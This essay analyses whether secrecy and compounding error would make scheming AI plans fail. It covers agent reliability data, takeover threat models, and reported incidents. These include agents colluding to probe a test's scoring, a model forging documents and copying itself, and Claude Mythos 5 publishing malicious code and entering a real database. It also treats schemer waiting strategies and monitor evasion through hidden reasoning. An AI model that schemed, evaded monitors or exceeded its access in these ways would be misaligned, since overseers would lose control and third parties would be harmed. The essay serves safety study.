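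METR released its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other new models can complete tasks that take a person roughly one working week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

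In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used earlier METR data to study how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. He proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If its half-life is one hour, it would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the chance of success.

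This model fitted the agents fairly well. The best of them at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People did not fit the model. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, though he noted that the data combined people of different abilities, which can produce the same pattern.

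Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard rate to change. For an agent with a 50% horizon of T, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model and for people, with a human value of about 0.37. Hamilton puts the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, while Ord describes them as clustering around 0.6. Newer models had longer horizons, but their k was no closer to the human value.

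In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result. A more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one, but he was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours. The table shows how its chance of success depends on k.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Human-like (k = 0.37) |
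| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

With k = 0.6, the agent completes a 32-hour task about three times as often as the constant-hazard model predicts. But it does worse on short tasks. It is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 25 seconds, compared with seven minutes if the hazard is constant.

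With a declining hazard, the disadvantage of hiding still grows with task length, as the claim about compounding error predicts, but much more slowly than with a constant hazard. Suppose hiding cuts the agent's 50% horizon from eight hours to four without changing k. With a constant hazard, the open agent would succeed 1.1 times as often as the hidden one on a one-hour task, twice as often on an eight-hour task and 16 times as often on a 32-hour task. With k = 0.6, these ratios are 1.1, 1.4 and 2.3.

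### What a declining hazard may mean

METR's data show whether an agent completed each task but not when it went wrong. The hazard curve comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer ones, so it can't directly show that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a declining hazard even if no agent ever recovers from a mistake. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of all tasks and 32 hours on the other half. It fails on 27% of all tasks in the first two hours. After 32 hours, nearly all the surviving runs are on tasks with the longer half-life, and only about 4% of those runs fail in the next two hours. The hazard falls more than sixfold, although it is constant within each task. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that something like this happens. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours,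 GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Lengthening an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, and a single value of k doesn't capture this difference.

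The data also don't settle which curve is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with the logistic curve that METR uses, and each fitted seven of the models better. The curves agree closely in the middle but differ greatly at the ends. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve. Estimates of the task length at which an agent is almost perfectly reliable therefore deserve little weight, which makes it harder to predict how often a plan with many essential parts will succeed.

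The horizons are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the measured task lengths could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. ErnestScribbler's LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

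### How often agents repair their own mistakes

If hazard rates can't show whether agents recover from mistakes, researchers have to examine the steps within runs. Li and Cai (2026) did this in *ReflectPO* with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks in which an agent uses software tools over several turns. Another model judged which steps were wrong and whether the agent later corrected them.

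The agent made at least one mistake in 84% of runs. It later repaired 19% of its wrong steps, but it repaired every mistake in only 14% of the runs that contained one. On the harder benchmark, where it deals with simulated customers, it made mistakes in 96% of runs and repaired all of them in about 3% of those runs.

Some repairs were sensible. In one run, an agent had to set a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 yuan. It converted the amount to 2,857 dollars, but then set the limit in the dollar account to 20,000. On the next turn it noticed the mismatch and corrected it. The agent could compare the tool's answer with the instruction, so it did not need anyone to point out the error.

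In the 20-step plan used earlier, repairing 80% of errors raised the chance of success from 54% to 89%. Qwen3-8B's repair rate of 19% would raise it only to 61%. A much larger model would presumably repair more, so this figure is weak evidence about the best current agents.

Li and Cai also trained the model on examples of recovery. They had it resume failed runs with a hint from a stronger model about what had gone wrong, then removed the hints and rewarded better outcomes. The model's average score on the two benchmarks rose from 39.6 to 45.4. Ordinary training for success had reduced the number of mistakes but barely changed the share the model repaired. Recovery training raised that share by only about 2.5 percentage points more than ordinary training did. Avoiding mistakes and repairing them therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

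### Returning to an earlier state

An agent that knows it has made a mistake may still be unable to undo it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the agent's files and its record of the conversation at every step. When the agent decides it is stuck, it can choose an earlier point, restore both, and continue with a note about what it has learned.

The researchers tested the system on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program reported the first requirement it had not met. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments when it had to continue from where it was, and 87.8% when it could go back. The researchers also took 50 runs in which the agent had got stuck and continued each one both ways. The agent finished 8% of them when it had to continue from where it was, and 30% when it could go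 back.

In one assignment, for example, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue image files, including six deliberately broken ones that had to stay unchanged. Using the wrong setting, it overwrote all six. When it kept going, it made new broken files that did not match the originals. When it could only restart from the beginning, it got the originals back but lost its finished repairs, and it failed all 26 attempts. When it could return to just before the mistake, it recovered the files, kept the repairs and met all ten requirements.

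Being able to go back helped the agent modestly on the shortest tasks and much more on the others, which fits the prediction that losing the ability to correct mistakes hurts long plans more. But Zhuang and colleagues sorted the tasks by how long the agent worked on them when it could not go back. An agent that gets stuck tends to keep trying, so the long group probably contains more of the tasks on which going back would help, however long those tasks really are.

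Restoring only part of the situation could be worse than restoring nothing. The agent completed 62.2% of the assignments without going back at all, but only 43.9% when its record went back to the earlier point and its files did not, which left it working from a record that no longer matched its files. Without the note about what had gone wrong, it completed 51.2%.

AgentRewind can restore files in the agent's own workspace, but it can't undo actions outside that workspace, such as a request to another company's server. Plans that involve other people depend on actions that can't be undone, such as sending a message to an accomplice. A hidden agent could freely undo changes to a program it is writing privately, but it would have far fewer chances to undo mistakes once its plan reached the outside world.

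### Why agents are poor judges of their own work

The agents in AgentRewind decided for themselves when to go back, but they also had accurate feedback from an outside program that checked whether their work was still failing. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on this feedback. An agent carrying out a hidden plan could not submit the hidden part for inspection, so it would have to judge its own progress.

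Models are bad at catching and fixing their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that self-correction does not reliably improve a model's reasoning unless the model has something external to check against. It also describes agents that declare a half-finished job done. Li and Cai cite results from a benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, in which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognizing errors from elsewhere.

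Suppose a hidden agent writes half of a program and records the job as finished. It would then plan its next step as if the program worked, much as faked results could mislead other teams in the Soviet bioweapons programme.

Agents are bad at checking their own work mainly because they often still hold the belief that caused the mistake. An agent that has misread an instruction will check its work against the misreading and find nothing wrong. Suppose that half of an agent's errors come from such false beliefs, and that it catches 80% of the rest. One self-check then repairs 40% of its errors, and the 20-step plan succeeds 70% of the time. However many times the agent checks itself, it can't repair more than half of its errors, so the success rate can't rise above 74%. A single outside check that repairs 80% of all errors gives a success rate of 89%.

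An agent can also check its work without a person's help by running its program. A crash does not depend on what the agent believes, and the agent can learn from it in private. This limits how much hiding would hurt an agent that mostly writes code. The agent would still have to be careful about tests it wrote itself, since these can contain the same misunderstanding as the program.

Outside programming, useful checks are harder to get without other people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article on the parts of METR's update that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone planning in the open can show a doubtful design to a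 colleague before building on it. An agent with the same weakness that hid its plan would have to trust its own judgment, and might not discover that the design was useless until several steps later.

### Measuring the effect of hiding

None of these studies measures the secrecy penalty, because none compared agents that had to hide with agents that did not. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) reports that AI agents solved a set of security tasks in 68.4% of attempts but did so unobtrusively in only 43.8%. This gap does not show that hiding lowers the solve rate, because many of the attempts that succeeded obtrusively might still have succeeded if the agents had taken more care.

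A proper test would give the same agent the same tasks, at several lengths, with and without a need for concealment. It would also have to keep the opposition equal in both conditions. If a watcher stops the agents it catches, the results will mix failures caused by exposure with those caused by execution error. Researchers, unlike historians, can avoid this by having the watcher record its suspicions without interfering, letting every run continue to the end, and counting the mistakes in all of them. The agents would still need a reason to avoid discovery, such as a lower score for flagged runs.

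Hidden-role games could be used to measure the secrecy penalty by giving one player a long task of their own alongside the game, such as collecting pieces of information in a certain order, and varying only whether the others may know about it. The others would need to have no reason to obstruct the task in either case. The game's own roles don't allow a fair comparison. In Werewolf, for example, a few players secretly belong to a team that eliminates the others, who try to work out who they are. The two teams' win rates don't measure the secrecy penalty, because the teams have different jobs and different numbers of players. Making the werewolves' identities public wouldn't solve this, since the other players would vote them out.

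The number of runs would be manageable. Suppose again that hiding cuts an eight-hour horizon to four hours and that k = 0.6. The success rate would fall from 82% to 74% on one-hour tasks, from 50% to 35% on eight-hour tasks, and from 20% to 9% on 32-hour tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting these differences at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 420, 170 and 150 independent runs per condition for the three task lengths. They would also need a variety of tasks, because repeated attempts at one task are not fully independent. Showing that the ratio rises with length would take even more runs, but the experiment would still be far more practical than finding hundreds of matched coups.

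### Reasoning that leaves no written trace

Hiding a plan could also make an AI agent reason less well, an effect with no close human equivalent. People can plan silently, but many language models do their best work when they write out their reasoning, which their overseers can often read. An agent with a hidden plan would have to either write it down where someone might see it or work it out without writing. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, models without written reasoning managed far fewer steps and were more easily misled by their own mistakes. An agent that avoided writing down its plan would therefore do worse even if it received all the feedback it wanted.

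This part of the penalty may be shrinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An OpenAI study by Wang and others, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that this ability closely follows improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If so, the ability should keep growing as models improve in general, even if nobody trains for it.

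*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) was probably between 15 and 40 minutes of human time on a collection of mostly short-answer tests, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is shaky because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the tests, which left too few hard questions to show where it begins to fail. The analysis compensated by adding ten imaginary tests with much longer questions and assuming that Astra would fail them all. Without these, the estimate is two and a half hours.

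Even the higher figure is much shorter than the working week that Astra can manage with written reasoning and tools. But the two measurements use different tasks, so their ratio would not measure the secrecy penalty. The shorter horizon also comes from questions that the model answers in one go. During a long task, an agent could reason silently before each action and see the result before reasoning again, so a plan might extend well beyond 40 minutes if each decision is simple enough.

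Better silent reasoning would help an agent hiding its plan choose the next step, but its decisions would still have to fit together. In AgentRewind, the agent did much worse when it lost its note about what had already gone wrong, and an agent hiding its plan could not safely keep such a note in plain words. Better silent reasoning also would not tell the agent how other people had reacted to its last step.

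## What the argument implies for scheming AI

An AI system that secretly worked against its developers would face many of the same difficulties as other secret planners, and some writers find this mildly reassuring. The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, comes closest to stating the full argument. The title refers to a video-game player who charges at the monsters before his team is ready. The argument has four premises:

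1. A hidden plan that does great harm has many dependent steps.
2. The AI can't predict how all of them will turn out.
3. Concealment cuts off much of the feedback that would correct its predictions.
4. People notice when such a plan fails.

If all four are true, early schemers should either fail in plain view or keep to plans short enough to work without correction.

titotal adds that if there are many schemers, the first to act will be the one that most overrates its chances. Waiting is risky, because developers may shut a schemer down or release a stronger AI with different aims. In titotal's simulation, a thousand schemers each estimate how many years they must prepare to have an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years. With only ten schemers, it most often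 comes after about 7.5 years.

The simulation assumes that schemers make independent errors. The first attack is then premature unless every estimate is ten years or more, and the chance of that is 12.5% with three schemers and 0.1% with ten. A thousand copies of one model would probably share most of their errors and behave more like a single schemer, which has an even chance of waiting long enough. The simulation covers only the timing of the first attack, and a premature attack might still succeed.

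### Harm from a single step

Google DeepMind relied on something like the first premise in a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that a scheming AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

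*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that DeepMind had not shown that a scheming AI would need such stealth, because a single change that passes ordinary checks can do enormous damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

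Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's was above it. Both were accidents, so they show how much damage one step can do rather than how easily someone could do it on purpose. An attacker usually wants a particular kind of damage, which takes more knowledge than causing damage of any kind. Still, the CrowdStrike case shows that severe harm doesn't always require a long plan. Errors can't compound in a plan with only one step, so secrecy makes it only slightly less reliable.

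The first premise is more plausible for a takeover. People can repair crashed computers, so an AI that wanted lasting control would have to keep succeeding after everyone knew about its plan. It could then use feedback freely, but it would face all the opposition it had been hiding from.

The reviewers also describe how one model could weaken a developer's safety systems and a later model could exploit the weakness. Each model's part of the plan might be short, but the first might never learn whether its part had worked. Staff who rely too much on AI could accidentally weaken the same systems, even if no model is scheming.

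The reviewers found gaps in the argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have carried out a harmful plan, but they did not show that it could have. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model.

### How much better prediction helps

Barak and Edelman defend a version of the second premise in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They argue that events involving many people are chaotic, so beyond some point even a very capable planner can't predict them better than simple rules of thumb can. They expect AI to have its largest advantage in work that people can check piece by piece, such as engineering, and a much smaller one in strategies that take years. People assisted by AI that does such short-term work could then compete with an AI that had long-term plans of its own.

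One piece of evidence is that Swedish men who ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored lower on the army's cognitive test than men who became doctors, but earned about three times as much. This suggests that running a large company depends on more than the abilities the test measures. The comparison is only weak evidence about a planner whose abilities are far outside the human range.

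The drift model from earlier shows when better prediction helps most. Suppose a planner's new errors at each step become ten times smaller. If existing errors grow by a tenth per step, the plan now takes 44 steps to drift as far off course as it previously did in 20. If existing errors stay the same size, it takes 2,000 steps. If they fade by a tenth per step, the plan never drifts that far.

Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strongest for plans that depend on how a market, a crowd or a government will react. It is much weaker for plans that run mostly inside software, which tends to be more predictable. Better prediction makes longer plans workable in all three cases, so the second premise becomes less reassuring as models improve, and the time horizons of the best agents are doubling every few months.

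### Assigned work and cooperating copies

Many secret planners have to invent a cover story, but an AI doing its assigned work already has one. An AI whose job is to find faults in a company's software learns where the faults are and which repairs failed without arousing suspicion. According to a review of DeepMind's safety case, situational awareness and some of the abilities underlying stealth make an AI more useful as a product. Developers will therefore keep building them in.

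This considerably weakens the third premise for technical knowledge. But assigned work provides less information about how people would respond to the hidden part of a plan. An AI could answer thousands of questions about a company's emergency procedures and still not know what the managers would do in an emergency the AI had caused.

Cooperating copies of one model could also avoid some of the problems that human conspirators face. They would presumably have more similar aims than a terrorist leader's subordinates, so they would need fewer of the risky records that Shapiro describes. titotal doubts that AIs could cooperate well, because even a rational AI could not be sure that the others were rational, and each might gain by betraying the group. But that objection applies mainly to AIs from different developers.

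Large numbers of agents have already cooperated without permission. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarizes an August 2026 report on about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that nobody had approved, and 700 of them took part in an attack. According to METR's reconstruction, they were trying to find out how a test called ExploitGym calculated scores. The incident doesn't show that agents would keep pursuing a hidden aim for months.

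Adding copies also creates new ways to fail. If each of 700 copies independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing the plan, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. And copies that share the same blind spots gain little from checking each other's work.

### Failures that people miss or misread

Incidents involving agents that weren't hiding anything already count against the fourth premise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Staff found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

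Anthropic also changed its mind about what the incidents meant. In July it considered them closer to operational failures in the testing, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. The transcripts already contained the evidence of misconduct in July.

Ordinary faults make deliberate ones harder to recognize. AI agents sometimes claim to have finished work when they haven't, so a developer who finds another false report has little reason to suspect a plot. The warden in the square-root law has a similar problem if he doesn't know how much noise to expect.

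*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the dangers of superintelligence, raises two further objections. First, an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make clumsy mistakes, so any visible failure would come from a much weaker system. People might then draw the wrong lesson, for example that the weak system needed to be smarter. Second, developers can't learn much from a failure they don't understand. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to particular wires and materials, whereas AI developers usually just retrain a misbehaving system until the behaviour becomes rare.

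The second objection seems stronger, because the first assumes that a superintelligent planner would have solved the problem of prediction, which is part of what is in dispute. titotal expects people to respond forcefully to a failed attack, as they did after 11 September 2001. But the COVID pandemic did not lead to a ban on the riskiest virus research, a point made on the book's website. So early schemers could fail visibly, as the argument implies, and later ones could still be nearly as dangerous.

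### Waiting for a better chance

A schemer can avoid an early failure by behaving well until it expects to win. While it waits, it has little to hide except its intentions, but it gets no direct feedback on the steps it hasn't taken. The earlier 20-step plan, carried out without checks, would succeed only 54% of the time however long the schemer had waited.

Waiting can still improve the odds in other ways. The schemer may learn from its assigned work, and if people hand over more control of companies and infrastructure to AI systems, the plan may need fewer steps. But the schemer's developers may replace it or change its aims before it acts. If the chance of that is 5% each month, the schemer has a 54% chance of lasting a year unchanged. If it has a 20% chance of winning today, waiting a year makes sense only if its chance of winning, should it last that long, would be above 37%.

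An AI that expected its successors to share its aims would lose less by being replaced, so it would have more reason to wait. A very cautious AI might also wait until it was nearly certain to succeed. titotal replies that not every AI would be so cautious, and that a flawed one might gamble on poor odds because it expected a better model to replace it soon. This is reasonable if many different models are scheming, but if only a few are, they could all be patient.

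### First critical tries on both sides

AI safety researchers usually discuss the lack of a trial run as a problem for humans, often saying that people must get AI alignment right on the "first critical try." In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties this phrase to the first moment when AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they could disempower humanity if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AIs choose to do.

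A single AI could have this advantage, or several could have it if they could coordinate. Carlsmith adds a third possibility, in which many AIs seek power separately but so close in time that people can't recover. He thinks people may be able to keep any single AI from gaining the advantage, but that the other two cases would be harder to prevent. Defending against one powerful AI may require relying on others.

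Carlsmith notes that people can learn from smaller failures, including failed takeovers, and that they sometimes get difficult things right the first time. The engineers behind the moon landing learned enough from less dangerous work to be fairly confident it would succeed. AI is harder because a model may behave differently when it has a real chance to take over. In another essay, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes." Developers can test a model when it has no such chance, but they can't safely test it by giving it one.

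A waiting schemer has the same problem in reverse, since it can't find out whether a takeover would work without attempting one. But developers are in a better position, because they can run huge numbers of harmless tests, change one detail at a time and discuss the results openly. A schemer can't run repeated trials of how governments would respond to a revolt. It also needs a long series of actions to succeed despite resistance, whereas developers need the AI to refuse the opportunities it actually gets.

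The schemer has advantages too. It can choose when to act, while people may not know that the critical moment has arrived. It may be deliberately misleading its developers during tests. And because schemers need to succeed only once, people have to be right about every new model.

How much that last advantage matters depends on whether people notice failures. Suppose that schemers make 20 separate attempts, each with a 5% chance of success. If nobody notices the failures, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 64%. If people notice half of all failures, and stop further attempts when they do, the chance falls to about 10%. So even if a single undetected schemer is in a harder position than its developers, a long succession of schemers may not be.

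### What good behaviour is evidence of

If a model has had several chances to scheme and nobody has seen it try, how reassuring is this? Suppose there is a 10% prior probability that the model is a schemer, and that it has had five opportunities without a visible attempt. Assume that an honest model never appears to scheme, and that a schemer has the same independent chance x of making an attempt that people notice at each opportunity. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model is a schemer is now:

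0.1 × (1 − x)⁵ / (0.1 × (1 − x)⁵ + 0.9)

The probability falls to about 1.8% if x is 30%, and to about 9.1% if the schemer mostly waits, so that x is only 2%. The table adds two cases and shows how many quiet opportunities would reduce the probability to 1%.

| Chance that people notice a schemer at each opportunity | Probability of scheming after 5 | After 20 | Opportunities needed to reach 1% |
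| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.8% | Below 0.01% | 7 |
| 10% | 6.2% | 1.3% | 23 |
| 2% | 9.1% | 6.9% | 119 |
| 0% | 10% | 10% | No number is enough |

In practice, nobody knows which row applies. Suppose a schemer is equally likely to be impatient, with a 30% chance of acting at each opportunity, or patient, with a 2% chance. Five opportunities without misbehaviour then reduce the probability of scheming from 10% to 5.6%. But good behaviour mostly rules out the impatient schemers, which would have been easiest to catch, so if the model is a schemer after all, there is now an 84% chance that it is the patient kind.

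The assumption of independence also matters. A schemer waiting for one particular kind of opportunity will ignore all the others, so a hundred opportunities of the wrong kind provide almost no evidence. The same is true if the model recognizes the opportunities as tests.

Evaluators reason this way about real models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. At the time, nobody had noticed the January incident, which involved an early version of the same model running in a security test without its usual safeguards. The incident therefore doesn't contradict what METR said about public use, but it shows that an absence of known incidents can partly reflect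 how hard people have looked.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* reports a similar update, from about 25% to about 15%, on the chance that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold would scheme. One reason was that the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek R1 showed no scheming in ordinary training. An update of this size would follow if no one noticed scheming on five occasions, and a schemer had about a 12% chance of being noticed on each. A commenter replied that one OpenAI model had reasoned at great length about how to get reward. The author answered that those examples came from tests that put pressure on the model to misbehave, and agreed to limit the claim to ordinary training.

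### Tests of covert actions

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests that OpenAI developed with Apollo Research to measure how often models take covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Across more than 180 test environments, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time and o4-mini 8.7%. The researchers then trained both models to reason about rules against deception before acting, and the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%.

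The training could have made the models more honest or better at hiding, and the two would look the same from outside. It also made them more likely to recognize a test. When the researchers edited this recognition out of a model's reasoning, covert actions increased. In a separate set of conversations that resembled ordinary use, training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%, although OpenAI measured deception differently there.

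How often a model schemes in tests depends heavily on the goal researchers give it. In one test from *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 had to report measurements to an auditor who might shut down the organization it worked for. It reported false values in 3% of runs with an ordinary goal, and in 21% when its instructions strongly stressed that goal. *SchemeArena* (2026) found that giving older models an explicit long-term goal raised their scheming rates to between 74% and 81%, while pressure alone added less than nine percentage points. These results show that models will often use covert means to pursue an assigned goal, but they don't measure how often a model would develop a hidden goal of its own.

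These results also provide little evidence about long secret plans. Reporting one false measurement takes one step, and repeating the lie when the auditor asks about it, which GPT-5 did in 18% of runs with the stronger goal, takes a second. If the argument about compounding error is right, secrecy should do little harm to plans this short.

Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) describes a longer plan from one of Apollo's older tests. An early version of Claude Opus 4 forged a legal document and a press release, made hidden copies of a model, and wrote programs to keep restoring the policy it favoured. The model set up one of the programs incorrectly, and Apollo thought the scheme would probably have failed even in the very simple test environment. This execution error in a hidden plan fits the argument well, but it comes from a single transcript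 of an old model, and a model that was hiding nothing could have made the same mistake.

Newer models are more capable. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its findings, reports that evaluations in November and December 2025 found OpenAI's models probably not capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on tests of sabotaging AI research and outperformed the human comparison group. In July, Apollo concluded only that it had found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk than the models it was compared with. A model can meet that standard even if it and the comparison models have all become more dangerous.

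Models recognizing tests has also become a larger problem. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned, because the model so often recognized the tests. This puts the tests close to the bottom row of the table in the Bayesian example.

### Reckless agents that hid nothing

The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, much longer than most of these tests. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

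The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Within about 70 actions, it decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It then took more than 1,300 actions to get past the obstacles to registering an account. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

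The model could see the result of each action and try something else when an action failed. The run therefore shows that an agent with plenty of feedback can pursue a long chain of dependent steps through repeated setbacks, but not that it could have done so in secret. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four incidents.

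Mythos 5 did make one error that it never corrected. It treated the real internet as part of the simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after deciding to upload the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers, but by action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15%.

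The model seemed less willing to reconsider its plan once it had acted on it. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. Agents can evidently compound an error even when they have the evidence against it. A schemer with the same habit would probably overrate its chances and act too early, as titotal predicts.

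However, the same error made the misconduct harder to catch. Anthropic later tested a new monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

The lack of concealment is only weak evidence against scheming, since the task was to attack something and the models had little reason to hide the attack. The assessment also leaves out a separate incident, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes briefly. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.
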